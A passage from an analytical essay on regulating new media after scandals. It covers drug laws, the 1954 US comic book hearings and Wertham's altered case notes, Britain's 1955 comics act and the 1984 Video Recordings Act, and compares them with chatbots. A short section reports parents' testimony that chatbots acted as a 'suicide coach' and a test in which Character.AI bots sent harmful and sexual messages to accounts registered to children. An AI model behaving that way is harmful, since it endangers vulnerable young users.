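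The amendments have lasted, though economists disagree about whether they did more good than harm. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that they sharply reduced the flow of new drugs and imposed large losses on the public. Peter Temin replied that much of the decline had started before 1962. Later work supported the view that approval rules keep some medicines off the market, and comparisons with Europe found that new drugs generally arrived later in America. One critic, Dale Gieringer, estimated in 1985 that this delay had killed far more people than the FDA's caution had saved. *Dying for Regulatory Reform*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists both drug laws among Congress's "exaggerated legislative responses to perceived health crises".

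This objection should be taken seriously because shocking cases are one-sided evidence. Everyone can see a child whom a drug has harmed, but a patient who dies because a good drug came two years late looks like any other patient who died of the disease. In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews, and according to Marc Law, a study ten years later linked quicker approvals to more bad reactions. Slow and fast approvals both lead to deaths, and a legislature that looks only at scandals will count the deaths caused by harmful drugs but miss those caused by delay.

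### Why a medium is harder to judge than a medicine

Drug disasters support the argument for acting on shocking cases unusually well. Every bottle of Elixir Sulfanilamide contained the same solvent, which damaged kidneys in the same way in Tulsa and in South Carolina and could be tested on animals. Thalidomide caused deformities that doctors otherwise rarely saw, so researchers could trace them to the drug.

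Comic books and social networks don't produce a distinctive illness. Teenagers became delinquent before comics and attempted suicide before smartphones, so researchers have to separate the effect of a medium from everything else in a child's life. They can't ethically expose a random half of a school to something they believe might kill, so they have to use slower methods.

Chatbots fall somewhere between the two. No laboratory test can show that a chatbot's words caused a death, but investigators can read the company's logs, and testers can open a new account, pose as a lonely thirteen-year-old and see how the chatbot replies.

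### What bereaved parents argue

Parents who have lost children attach great importance to those logs. Several testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. Matthew Raine, whose sixteen-year-old son had died that April, told senators that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper and ended as "a suicide coach". Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her son's death, said the company had withheld his last messages from her by calling them trade secrets.

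Their general argument is that companies design these products to win a child's trust and hold attention, so the resulting harm comes from a faulty product, which legislators should treat as they would a faulty car seat. Families who blame social media make the same argument. ParentsSOS, an American group of such families, campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not harm minors.

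The parents also reject the advice to rely on education and household rules. A parent can't discuss a conversation that the child keeps private and the company won't release, and several of them had thought their children were doing schoolwork or chatting with friends. The accused companies hold the evidence about harm, so a legislature that waits for proof must rely on them to supply it. The parallel with 1937 is fairly close, since Massengill's shipping records allowed inspectors to find the elixir.

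Advocacy groups have tried to produce evidence of their own. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once. The groups treat this figure as a measure of how many children are exposed. When use is this widespread, individual deaths call for the same caution as in the headset example.

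Evidence about what the product does is more telling. *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the American campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, describes 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI's bots and adults using accounts registered to children. The testers recorded 669 exchanges that they judged harmful, including sexual ones. They worked for groups that wanted a particular result, and their total doesn't show how often real children receive such messages or what the messages do to them. But the test is direct evidence of what the bots can say to accounts registered to children.

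### Where the two sides disagree

The advocates of restraint and the defenders of laws made after scandals often talk past each other, because each side picks the episodes that suit it. Their real disagreements are about facts, or at least partly so, and the record of earlier media can test them:

- Does the case behind a law show a common harm? The elixir poisoned people wherever it went. A single death that a family links to a comic or a chatbot might be the visible part of a widespread injury, or it might be one tragedy among millions of harmless uses.
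- Does haste spoil a law? Copeland's clause went from disaster to statute in about eight months and lasted, but it joined a bill that Congress had argued over for five years. Dickinson thinks legislators lack the knowledge to write good technology law at any speed.
- Can research decide in time? Chemists identified the poison in the elixir almost at once. Orben expects the answer about a new medium to arrive after the public has moved on.
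- Which laws survive, and what do they do? American courts may strike down a restriction on media as a restriction on speech, an objection that hardly arises with antifreeze. A law that survives may still go unenforced, or may do damage that nobody counts.
- Is AI a medium at all? A chatbot talks as a book or a film does, but it also answers one particular person and a company can alter it overnight, while the agents that worry people about frontier AI act on computers without an audience. If AI is more like a drug than a comic book, testing before sale is the obvious precedent, and the history of media panics is a much weaker guide.

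## Comic books: was the evidence true?

Nearly every child in 1950s America read comic books, so a child who got into trouble had almost certainly read them too. Market surveys put the share of readers above 90 per cent among children and above 80 per cent among teenagers, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. A delinquent with a pile of comics was therefore weak evidence that comics did harm, just as one death among the two million headset users is weak evidence against headsets, because both cases would be expected even if the products were harmless. Testing whether comics did harm required comparing heavy readers of violent comics with similar children who read few or none.

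The number of comic book titles rose from about 150 in 1940 to more than 650 in 1953, and average monthly circulation rose from 17 million copies to 68 million, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Most issues cost ten cents. By the spring of 1954, about a fifth of the output dealt with crime or horror. Some stories were gruesome. In one, a woman kills her alcoholic husband with an axe, hides pieces of his body in his liquor bottles and returns the bottles to the bootlegger for a refund.

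### The case against comics before 1954

The campaign against comic books was already old by the 1954 Senate hearings that people usually remember. In *The Uncanny Adventures of (I Hate) Dr. Wertham* (2016), Carol Tilley, who studies libraries and young readers at the University of Illinois, describes 1954 as the final stage of a frenzy that peaked in 1948. That year the National Association of Prosecuting Attorneys called for laws against selling objectionable comics to juveniles, and some communities passed ordinances. The campaign drew on many cases. Hastings (2022), in *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*, lists newspaper stories that blamed comics for burglary, torture, murder and the theft of a plane.

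Fredric Wertham, the most prominent critic of comic books, was a German-born psychiatrist who had examined convicted felons for a New York court and started a clinic in Harlem with a volunteer staff in 1946. His medical standing and his stories about patients set him apart from the teachers, librarians and police officers who also disliked comics.

Other people had checked the claim and found little to support it. In 1949 Frederic Thrasher, a professor who wrote on delinquency, objected that Wertham relied on a few extreme cases, and concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that comics did, or did not, have a significant relation to delinquency. In February 1950 a committee of the New York legislature reported that it had insufficient evidence of a link, according to Moore's *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent*. Wertham himself had designed a questionnaire for Senator Estes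 Kefauver's committee. American Heritage's *Funny Business* reports that almost 70 per cent of the psychiatrists who replied opposed banning any comics. Nearly 60 per cent saw no link between comics and delinquency, though a sizeable minority did not rule one out.

Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in 1954, to coincide with the new hearings. It argued that crime comics corrupt children. It defined a crime comic as any comic that showed a crime, which covered *Superman* and most of the market. The book had no citations or bibliography. The *New York Times* praised it anyway, and the National Education Association chose it as book of the year.

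### Three days of hearings

The Senate's subcommittee on juvenile delinquency, set up in 1953, held televised hearings on comics in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June 1954. Wertham testified on the first afternoon. He is more careful about causes in the US Senate's *Testimony of Dr. Frederic Wertham* than his reputation suggests. He said that no one versed in clinical research would call comics the sole cause of delinquency, but that they were "an important contributing factor in many cases". He also thought they mainly affected normal children, while the most disturbed were too absorbed in their own fantasies to be much influenced.

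Wertham's evidence was weaker than his claim. He described an unnamed school of about 1,800 pupils where boys had broken one child's arm and knocked another unconscious, and where 26 girls had become pregnant in a year. He said most of those involved were great readers of comics, but so were most pupils in other American schools. When Kefauver asked how many children he had studied, Wertham said more than 500 a year and "hundreds and hundreds", and finally "some thousands". He also offered to repeat every word of his book under oath.

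When Kefauver asked whether comics worked by repetition, as Nazi propaganda had, Wertham made his most famous remark: "I think Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry." He said the industry reached children at a younger age. But he also said he detested censorship, and wanted only to stop shops from displaying or selling such comics to children under 15.

William Gaines, who published Entertaining Comics, a line that included *The Vault of Horror*, testified next at his own request. In the US Senate's *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, he argues that delinquency comes from a child's real surroundings and that no comic ever ruined anyone. He also accused Wertham of telling a half-truth. Wertham had cited a comic that repeated an ethnic slur twelve times as proof that the industry taught race hatred. Gaines had published the story, and its purpose was to attack prejudice and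 mob violence.

A lawyer for the subcommittee then asked why a comic that could teach children tolerance could not also teach them cruelty. Gaines answered that his stories carried a message only when the captions spelled one out. That was a poor answer, and he admitted that he had never tested how his stories affected children. He tried them on friends' children to see whether they enjoyed them and guessed the endings.

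Kefauver held up a cover that showed a man with a bloody axe and a woman's severed head, and asked Gaines if it was in good taste. Gaines said it was, for a horror comic. He said it would have been in bad taste if the man had held the head higher so that blood dripped from the neck. The exchange made Gaines look callous, but the senators were asking whether such pictures led children into crime, and the cover was not evidence either way.

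### What the subcommittee recommended

In the subcommittee's interim report of March 1955, the senators "flatly" rejected government censorship and did not recommend a law against comics. They also considered a federal ban on tie-in sales, in which wholesalers made newsdealers take crime comics to get the popular magazines, but decided it was not needed at the time. They asked the Attorney General whether existing antitrust law covered the practice.

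The senators knew that Wertham's evidence was weak. They summarised Thrasher's criticism and added that Wertham had never described the control groups he said he had used. They reported that most experts thought crime comics unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent, though some thought the comics might encourage children who were already in trouble. The witnesses on the other side had conflicts of interest. The Child Study Association of America, which had published fairly favourable reviews of comics, took donations from a large comics publisher that also employed one of the association's staff as a consultant.

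The senators concluded that the country could not afford the "calculated risk" of giving children crime and horror comics. They called for long-term research but did not want precautions to wait for it, and they said publishers should remove material that might do harm, not only material proven to. They were applying the precautionary principle that Thierer objects to, but without a statute. They ended by threatening that "other ways and means" would be found if the publishers failed to regulate themselves.

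### What the case notes contained

The Library of Congress kept Wertham's papers closed to almost all researchers for nearly thirty years. After it opened them in 2010, Tilley looked for the many letters that librarians had supposedly sent him and found about a dozen. She also noticed that the children's words in the files did not match those in his book, and she published a comparison in *Seducing the Innocent* (Tilley, 2012). Her lecture *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (Tilley, 2019) added three more children, the last three in this table.

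| Child | In Wertham's book | In the case notes |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of 13, on probation for sexually abusing another boy | A "special devotee" of Batman, who saw his own conduct in Batman and Robin | He preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and the other boy had earlier assaulted him |
| Carlisle, 15 | His remarks appear to come from five boys aged 13 to 15 | One boy, who also said that films had taught him about robbery |
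| Dorothy, 13 | A truant because she admired crime comics and the heroine Sheena | She also had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away |
| Ralph | An 11-year-old who had learned from comics to attack a smaller boy | A 13-year-old with a heart defect and poor eyesight, whom nobody at the clinic had met |
| Vivian | An expert on love comics who retold a theft from one of them | The theft came from *Crime Does Not Pay*, and she was not a great reader of comics |
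| Richard, whom Wertham called Gerald | He shot at a policeman with an air gun | Another boy fired the shot, and Richard owned no such gun |

Wertham never met Dorothy either. She was a patient of his colleague Hilde Mosse, and he did not tell his readers so. The Escapist, a magazine about games, reports a smaller example. Wertham wrote that a seven-year-old had nightmares about turning into a beetle, like the hero Blue Beetle. According to the notes, the boy remembered having nightmares but could not remember anything about them, and Blue Beetle does not turn into a beetle in the comic.

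Wertham still has defenders. An essay on The Beat, a comics news site, points out that Tilley damaged Wertham's reputation with a handful of anecdotes and did not count how many of his claims were well founded. The essay also says that writers of popular psychiatry often alter cases to protect their patients, and that Wertham acknowledged using his colleagues' work. He also denied that comics alone caused crime. The essay credits his research with helping to end racial segregation in American schools.

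The first objection is fair, since nobody should infer an error rate from chosen examples, whether Wertham's or Tilley's. But disguise explains only some of the changes. A writer who protects a patient may alter a name or an age, or merge several people into one. Wertham instead made one boy's account, Carlisle's, look like five separate ones, which exaggerated how common the problem was. Protecting privacy also doesn't require leaving out an earlier assault or blaming the wrong boy for a shooting. We can learn a good deal about Wertham's motives from his work against segregation, and Tilley, who calls herself a "reluctant witness" in Boing Boing (2013), does not treat him as a simple villain. She also points out that many of the children whose words he changed were poor, abused or not white.

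Some of what Wertham said about comics was right, and anyone could check it by reading them. Subcommittee staff found the same beheadings and triumphant murderers. They also found a full-page advertisement offering throwing daggers, a crossbow and a .22-calibre automatic by post. Buyers were asked to state their age but didn't have to prove it. Selling weapons to children is dangerous whatever stories appear alongside the advertisement, and a narrow rule could have dealt with it.

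Tilley's discovery removes the best-known evidence that comics did harm, but it does not prove that they were harmless. The question is as open as Thrasher left it in 1949. The case only partly fits Orben's account of panics, in which good evidence arrives too late to guide policy. Proof that Wertham had altered his cases took almost sixty years to emerge because he held the records, but the main weakness of his method was public five years before the hearings, and the senators acted despite it.

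### The Comics Code

Before the report came out, the publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America, which adopted the Comics Code on 26 October 1954. The industry was regulating itself to head off legislation.

The Code went far beyond delinquency. It banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, and vampires, ghouls, werewolves and the walking dead from stories. Good had to triumph over evil every time. Comics could not treat divorce humorously or show policemen, judges or government officials in a way that created disrespect for authority. The Code also required good grammar where possible. A final clause prohibited anything else that went against the Code's "spirit and intent".

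The industry had tried to regulate itself once before. In July 1948 some publishers formed an association with a six-point code that forbade scenes of sadistic torture and stories that made the police look stupid. Only 12 major publishers joined, and they produced a third of the industry's output. Dell, a large publisher of children's titles, stayed out because it feared that a shared seal would protect the publishers of crime comics. By 1950 so many members had left that the association stopped reviewing comics, though the remaining publishers kept printing its seal on their covers.

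The 1954 rules were stricter than those of 1948, but the larger difference was enforcement. The new association hired Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, and a staff of reviewers who inspected each issue before it went to press. By the end of December, Murphy had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, about a quarter of them to make women look less curvaceous.

The Code had no legal force and depended on the companies that moved comics to the shops. Thirteen national distributors handled all the comics. They told printers where to send each issue and often advanced publishers part of the expected sales, so the senators had singled them out as a way to control the trade. Wholesalers and newsdealers under pressure from parents could avoid trouble by refusing comics without the seal, and a publisher could not survive without newsstands. Gaines soon had to give up comic books and turned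 one of his titles, *Mad*, into a humour magazine.

Reviewers also had wide discretion. Moore recounts that in 1956 Murphy rejected a science fiction story from Gaines's company because its hero, an astronaut, was revealed at the end to be black. The Code itself forbade ridicule of any racial group.

Comics sales fell by half between 1954 and 1955, and the number of titles dropped from about 600 to about 200, according to figures that Moore takes from the media scholar Shawna Kidman. The number of publishers had also halved by 1956. The Code cannot explain the whole decline, because television was spreading and states were passing their own restrictions at the same time. Vivian's stepmother had told the clinic in 1951 that the girl read fewer comics now that she had a television. But the Code clearly caused the disappearance of horror comics, because it banned them outright. It is unknown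 whether fewer children turned to crime as a result. The long-term studies that the senators wanted could have helped answer that, but the publishers had already changed the comics.

The Code lasted longer than many statutes. Marvel left in 2001, and DC and Archie in 2011. American courts never had to decide whether the Code was constitutional, because it was a private agreement and the First Amendment restrains governments. The video game industry protected itself in the same way when it set up a ratings board in 1994.

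### Statutes in three countries

Moore lists about two dozen American states that restricted comics between 1951 and 1962, with more than half of the first laws coming in 1955. Some banned the sale of crime or obscene comics to everyone, some banned sales to minors, and many prohibited tie-in sales. North Dakota told its judges to consider the Comics Code and its seal when deciding whether a comic was obscene, which gave the industry's private rules a place in criminal law. Pennsylvania's governor signed a ban in 1956 despite a statement that the link with delinquency was "not capable of statistical demonstration".

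Courts struck down several of the broader measures. In *Winters v. New York* (1948) the Supreme Court had already invalidated a state law on crime publications because it was too vague, and Nebraska's attorney general cited the case in 1955 as a reason to rely on existing obscenity law. Washington's supreme court ruled in *Adams v. Hinkle* (1958) that the state's licence requirement for comics dealers was unconstitutional. In 1959 the California Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles County ban on selling crime comics to minors. Laws against obscene comics were easier to defend, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Congress had extended the ban on mailing obscene material in June 1955.

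Canada had acted earlier than most. In 1949 Davie Fulton, a member of parliament worried about delinquency, introduced a bill that made it an offence to print, publish or sell a crime comic, and it passed that December. Fulton later told the American senators that crime comics almost vanished from the newsstands within a year or so and that magazines about love and sex took their place. Then crime comics returned, along with horror comics. He said that prosecutors could not reach the main publishers, which were in the United States, that the public had stopped watching the newsstands, and that customs officers were unable or unwilling to act as censors. Even Wertham, whose work had influenced the Canadian debate, testified that the law did not work. Parliament did not repeal it until 2018.

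According to The National Archives' *Kapow! Fifties Britain versus the comics menace*, Britain's law followed several years of public pressure over "American style" comics, and officials collected samples for the prime minister, Winston Churchill. The UK Parliament's *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act, 1955* covers works that consist mainly of stories told in pictures and are likely to reach children. It applies only if the stories portray crimes, violence, cruelty or "incidents of a repulsive or horrible nature" and the publication as a whole would tend to corrupt a young reader. The maximum penalty was four months in prison and a fine of £100.

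Parliament drafted the Act with some care. Prosecutors in England and Wales needed the Attorney General's consent, and shopkeepers had a defence if they had not examined the comic and had no reason to suspect it. The Act also had a sunset clause, under which it would expire on 31 December 1965 "unless Parliament otherwise determines".

Nobody had used the Act by that date. A minister told the Commons that there had been only two prosecutions in England and Wales, both in 1970, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of debates. Parliament still kept the Act. It probably became permanent through a general bill "to make permanent certain expiring laws" (Hansard, *Expiring Laws*), which a minister presented in October 1969 and the Lords passed that December. A sunset clause gives legislators an occasion to reconsider a law, but they can renew it in a batch with others and hardly discuss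 it. Sunset clauses in AI laws would have the same weakness.

By December 1982, police and others had referred 48 cases involving horror comics to the Director of Public Prosecutions, according to Hansard (1982). Two prosecutions had ended in convictions, and a third was outstanding. The Act looks more like a dead letter, a law that stays in force but is almost never enforced, though the figures cannot rule out that it deterred publishers. Officials took almost none of the 48 cases to court, and horror comics had also become scarce in the United States, where Congress had passed no such ban. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications*, the current guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, still lists the offence among those they may consider, now with a maximum fine of £1,000.

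## Video nasties: what did haste cost?

Britain's 1955 law on horror comics led to two prosecutions in almost twenty years. The Video Recordings Act of 1984, passed after a similar alarm about horror films on tape, led to 1,703 convictions between 1995 and 2007 alone, according to Petley. spiked's *Let's finally erase this 'law' from the statutes* (2009) gives 1,659 prosecutions for the same years. The Act made it a crime to sell or rent almost any film on video without a certificate, or to supply a film to a customer younger than its certificate allowed. Its supporters relied on a statistic that researchers have since rejected. The Act is still in force, although in 2009 the government found that an oversight had made it unenforceable from the start.

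### Tapes that no censor had seen

Video recorders reached Britain in 1978. The big film companies held back at first because they feared piracy and smaller cinema audiences, so small distributors filled the shops. Petley reports that they could buy British rights to a film for as little as £1,000, and they mostly bought cheap horror and soft pornography. Distributors submitted cinema films to the British Board of Film Censors (BBFC), which the film industry had set up in 1912, but no law required anyone to submit a tape. Shops could therefore stock films with scenes the board had cut, as well as films it had refused, and rent them to children of any age.

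On 12 May 1982 the *Daily Mail* described a survey by a Scarborough teacher whose teenage pupils named *The Exorcist* and *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre* among their favourites. McKenna (2024) points out in *Don't be afraid, It's only business* that the journalist asked for stricter parents and said he did not want censorship. Eleven days later the *Sunday Times* was the first national paper to use the phrase "video nasties". It singled out a few titles, including *The Driller Killer* and *SS Experiment Camp*, and other papers repeated the list. On 9 June police raided three distributors and took more than a thousand cassettes.

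Prosecutors used the Obscene Publications Act of 1959, which they had applied mainly to pornography. They began with a procedure that let magistrates destroy the tapes but not punish the distributors. Mary Whitehouse, who ran a pressure group against sex and violence on television, called the hearings a "farce", though she admitted she had not seen the films. The Director of Public Prosecutions then promised to use the part of the Act that could send distributors to prison. In February 1984 a court sentenced one of them, David Hamilton Grant, to 18 months. According to Petley's (2021) review of Mark McKenna's *Nasty Business*, Grant's tape of *Nightmares in a Damaged Brain* contained 48 seconds that the BBFC had cut from the cinema version.

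The Director's office also kept a list of titles that it had prosecuted or might prosecute. The list had 32 titles in the summer of 1983 and 51 by January 1984, according to *Survey of the opinion of child and adolescent psychiatrists on the viewing of violent videos by children*. It eventually reached 72, and the courts upheld prosecutions against 39 of them, as McKenna writes in *Censor*. The list was a poor guide for shopkeepers trying to obey the law. Sight & Sound's *Vile VHS* (2021) notes that it included *Flesh for Frankenstein* but not the equally explicit *Blood for Dracula*. One forgettable melodrama seems to have been listed because a single customer complained.

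### Eleven weeks for the voluntary scheme

The government did not want a law at first. William Whitelaw, the home secretary, preferred a voluntary rating scheme that the BBFC was working out with the British Videogram Association, the distributors' trade body. In December 1982 a Labour MP, Gareth Wardell, introduced a bill against renting or selling adult videos to children. It failed in February 1983 for lack of government support, and a week later the *Mail* began a campaign under the slogan "Ban the Sadist Videos".

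The industry announced its scheme on 14 April. The association's Norman Abbott already doubted that ministers would give it a fair trial, and the Conservative manifesto for the June election promised legislation. On 30 June, eleven weeks after the scheme was announced, Margaret Thatcher told the Commons, "It is not enough to have voluntary regulation."

Critics at the time thought the reasons were political. Lord Houghton, a Labour peer, said that nothing had changed since Whitelaw's refusal except the manifesto. The media scholar Martin Barker argued that a government with a poor record on its promises wanted an issue on which it could look resolute. But the scheme did have a serious flaw. The BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act* explains that the large companies were happy to submit their films, but the small ones, which released most of the notorious titles, did not have to. Even a spokesman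 for the video shops, which were facing police raids, said that legislation "may not be a bad thing for the retailer".

By then the Home Office had almost finished a draft bill, which it passed to Graham Bright, a Conservative backbencher who had just come first in the ballot that gives a few MPs time for their own bills. Such bills usually fail, but ministers supported this one. Leon Brittan, the new home secretary, offered Bright "all the advice and assistance he requires" (Hansard, 1983). Petley thinks ministers chose this route because it was fast and spared them from consulting the video industry. Wardell and a Liberal MP, Simon Hughes, were among the bill's sponsors.

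On 1 November 1983 Bright showed MPs a reel of extracts compiled by a senior officer of the Obscene Publications Squad. *The Sun* reported that many of them "quit in disgust". Bright published the bill two days later, and on 11 November it passed its second reading, the main debate on its principles, without opposition. The reel proved that some tapes on sale were as horrible as the newspapers said. Like the comic book cover that Kefauver held up in 1954, it was not evidence of how many children had seen such material or how it had affected them.

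### Four children in ten

On 23 November the Parliamentary Group Video Enquiry announced that four in ten children over the age of six had seen a video nasty. Clifford Hill, a sociologist and theologian, compiled its report. The *Mail* put "Sadism for Six Year Olds" on its front page. The group's second report led to the *Mail* headline "Half of Children See Film Nasties" in March 1984, eight days before the Commons debated the final amendments.

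Petley calls the four-in-ten figure "entirely phony" and relies on Barker's detailed criticism of the enquiry. McKenna writes that critics later exposed it as flawed in method and fraudulent. Several broadsheets had already questioned in November 1983 whether the report was produced in good faith.

The enquiry relied on what children said they had watched, and a child may claim to have seen a forbidden film to impress friends. Two psychologists, Guy Cumberbatch and Paul Bates, reportedly tested for this by putting invented titles on a questionnaire and found that many children claimed to have seen them. The prosecutors' list of "nasties" also grew by more than half between the summer of 1983 and the following January, so the share of children who had seen one would have changed even if none of them had watched another film.

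Many children did watch violent films. In December 1982 a BBC radio programme found children as young as nine who said they watched *The Driller Killer* and similar films in bed, according to Tes' *Bedtime horror with video* (1982). These are again children's own claims, but adults remember the same thing. Turner (2022), in *Pause and Rewind*, collected questionnaires from 309 people who had been under 12 in 1980, and almost three-quarters had watched films above their age with friends. Turner recruited them mainly through Twitter and Facebook, so the survey cannot show how common this was. Edinburgh University Press' *1980s video memories* (2026), an interview about Turner's book on the same survey, disputes the idea that these children were passive victims. Parliament had good reason to think that some children were watching such films, but no sound estimate of how many.

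The false figure probably affected the outcome less than its fame suggests. The Conservatives had already promised a law when the enquiry first met on 27 June 1983, and the enquiry published the figure twelve days after the bill's second reading. The figure helped silence doubters, but the government would almost certainly have passed the bill without it.

### Two rape cases and what the reports left out

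The press offered individual crimes as proof that the films caused violence. On 28 June 1983 the *Mail* reported "Fury Over the Video Rapist", about an 18-year-old named Austin who had raped two women after watching what it called pornographic films. According to Petley, the rest of the article made clear that he watched horror films. The only one it named was *I Spit on Your Grave*, in which a woman kills the men who raped her. Austin's defence lawyer made the link, and he had a reason to blame something other than his client. The *Mail* mentioned that Austin had a low IQ and sniffed glue, but left out his seven previous offences for theft and burglary and his recent release from a detention centre.

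In August *The Times* quoted the wife of another rapist, Christopher Meah, who said he had been loving and considerate until he became addicted to violent videos. One of his two favourites was *The Thing*, which has an all-male cast and no sex. Petley thinks other facts explain Meah's behaviour better. His personality had changed severely after a 1979 car crash damaged his brain, and he had taken drink and drugs before the rape. He was also on bail for two earlier assaults, against the wishes of the police.

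None of this proves that the films had no influence on either man. But video recorders were spreading so fast that some violent men were bound to own one, just as some delinquents were bound to read comics. Eventually people blamed the films for almost anything. When someone sexually attacked ponies in the winter of 1983, a police spokesman told the *Mirror* that the culprit might be affected by "video nasties or a new moon".

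MPs were not much more careful. At the bill's report stage in March 1984, Sir Bernard Braine described a couple who had abused their two children after watching pornographic videos with them. Tim Brinton asked whether the film had come from the kind of shop the bill would regulate. Braine could not say, and added, "I do not regard it as relevant" (Hansard, 1984). The source mattered because the bill could do little about tapes that people got elsewhere. Brinton, a paid consultant to the distributors' association, also complained that MPs had not heard from ordinary customers.

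In October 1983 the polling company MORI found that 92 per cent of people had never been offended by a video cassette, and in March 1984 it found that 65 per cent opposed the government deciding which videos people could watch at home. Those people may still have wanted age ratings. The BBFC's *Classification Guidelines Public Consultation 2019* (2019) reported that 97 per cent of the public saw a need for them, though the board has an interest in that answer and ratings had been familiar for decades by then. The 1984 Act provided both ratings and bans, and people can easily want the first and resent the second.

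### What a conviction could not do

The best argument for the Act applied whether or not horror films made anyone violent. Under the obscenity law, the police could act only after a tape was on sale, when many copies were already in people's homes. A conviction in one court did not bind another, so the same film could be illegal in one town and on sale in the next. With certificates, distributors and shopkeepers would know in advance what they could sell, and to whom.

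But Denis Howell, who led for Labour on the bill, told the Commons in March 1984 that most of the worst videos had already gone from most dealers' shelves. Raids and prosecutions had achieved that, though they left shopkeepers to guess which videos could get them prosecuted. The main problem was that there was no reliable way to identify films unsuitable for children. Compulsory age ratings alone would have solved it, but Parliament also let the censor cut or refuse videos for adults.

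The bill spent almost a year in Parliament, and members improved it in committee. They required the censor to consider that people would watch the tapes at home. Parliament gained a veto over which body the home secretary appointed, and a right to annual reports. Hughes still compared the bill to "writing a blank cheque", because MPs were approving the power to censor before they knew exactly who would use it. The home secretary chose the BBFC, which changed "Censors" in its name to "Classification". Parliament was not especially quick to pass the bill, but ministers had acted hastily earlier, when they gave up on the industry's scheme before anyone could see whether the small companies would join.

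Much of the burden fell on small companies. Every title already on the market needed a certificate by September 1988. Distributors had to pay for each one, and many independents could not afford to have their old titles classified. The number of distributors fell from about 140 to about 65, and by 1988 six major companies had 80 per cent of the market. McKenna found that the trade body had complained to the advertising regulator about the independents' most lurid advertisements, which helped to build the case against them. The outcome resembles Dickinson's account of large firms benefiting from rules that small ones cannot bear. But the majors were arriving with popular films and would have taken much of the market anyway, and Petley concedes that it is hard to tell whether anyone intended the result.

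### The murder of James Bulger

In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool. British newspapers repeatedly connected the murder with a horror film, *Child's Play 3*, although Shail notes that no evidence directly linked them. Campaigners again wanted a stricter law, and this time experts supported them. The Independent's *Child experts link crime to video nasties* reported that 25 psychologists backed tighter controls and said they had been "naive" to deny a link between violent videos and violence by the young.

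Petley and Barker were unimpressed by this report. In *A collision course with censorship*, they contrast the attention the press gave it with the press's neglect of a Policy Studies Institute project, which found that young offenders watched much the same things as other young people. That finding counts against a large general effect, though it does not rule out an effect on a few disturbed children.

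Michael Howard, the home secretary, gave way to the campaign in 1994 and amended his criminal justice bill, as Barker (2002) recounts in *Ill Effects*. The amendment told the BBFC to pay special regard to any harm a video might cause to viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. It listed crime, drugs, violence, horror and sex as the subjects to watch for, all of which the board says it was already considering. A further order in 1995 gave the board the power to reopen old decisions under the new test, which it has never needed to use.

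The amendment was therefore largely symbolic for horror films, but *New Labour versus Horny Catbabe* describes how its wording caused the next government trouble over pornography. According to Petley (2000), in *The Censor and the State*, the appeals committee created by the 1984 Act overruled the BBFC in August 1999 and said it should pass seven sex videos for sale in licensed sex shops. When a censor must consider harm, a distributor can dispute whether there is any, which is easier than disputing a judgement of taste.

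### Twenty-five years without legal force

While the *Mail* was campaigning, the European Community adopted a directive to stop member states from using technical rules as hidden trade barriers. From March 1983 it required governments to send drafts of such rules, including labelling rules, to the European Commission, and normally to wait three months before adopting them. The Video Recordings Act required certificates and labels on every box, but Home Office officials never sent the Commission a draft. MCV's *Age ratings law in disarray* reports that officials missed the mistake again in 1993 and 1994.

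The European Court of Justice later ruled that states could not enforce such rules against individuals unless they had notified the European Commission of them. In August 2009 the government realised that the ruling applied to the 1984 Act and told the police to stop bringing prosecutions. For about five months, shops could sell adult videos and games to children without risking prosecution under the Act.

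The dates in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Video Recordings Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) show that the repair was quick. The government notified the Commission on 10 September 2009, the three months ended on 11 December, and ministers introduced a bill four days later. The Commons took it through every remaining stage on 6 January 2010, and it became law on 21 January. The new Act repealed the main sections of the 1984 Act and immediately revived them unchanged.

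In June 2010 the Court of Appeal accepted that the Act had been unenforceable but left past convictions standing, according to a case note from the barristers' group Brick Court Chambers (2010). Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal court rejects application to quash convictions over government's non-compliance with EC* describes defendants fined £30,000 for offences under the Act, with a confiscation order of £156,370 against each.

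The rush of 1983 does not readily explain the mistake, because the three-month wait would have fitted easily into the year or slightly less between the bill's first reading and its becoming law. The directive was new then, and officials also overlooked it in the 1990s, when they were in less of a hurry. Proper consultation with the industry might have brought the directive to light, since distributors stood to gain from an objection. The episode shows that a law can operate for a quarter of a century, and lead to more than a thousand convictions, before anyone checks whether it is valid.

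### Long life and doubtful use

The Act has stayed in use for more than forty years, while Britain's comics law fell almost entirely out of use. Part of the reason is that the Act gave a permanent organisation work and fee income, and shops could follow it by looking at the box. Parliament never seriously reconsidered it. The 2009 emergency was an opportunity to do so, as the sunset clause had been for the comics law, but both times MPs kept the existing law. In 2014 the government extended the Act to cover music, sports and documentary videos, previously exempt, if they contained material unsuitable for younger children.

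Whether the law protected children is much less certain. Most of Turner's respondents watched their forbidden films between 1987 and 1990, when the Act was largely or fully in force, so it clearly did not keep such films from them. Without the Act, children might have seen more or worse, because the number of video recorders in British homes rose from 230,000 in 1979 to 13.8 million in 1989, giving them far more opportunities. Later censors did not share the alarm of 1983, since almost all the films on the prosecutors' list are legally available again, some with small cuts.

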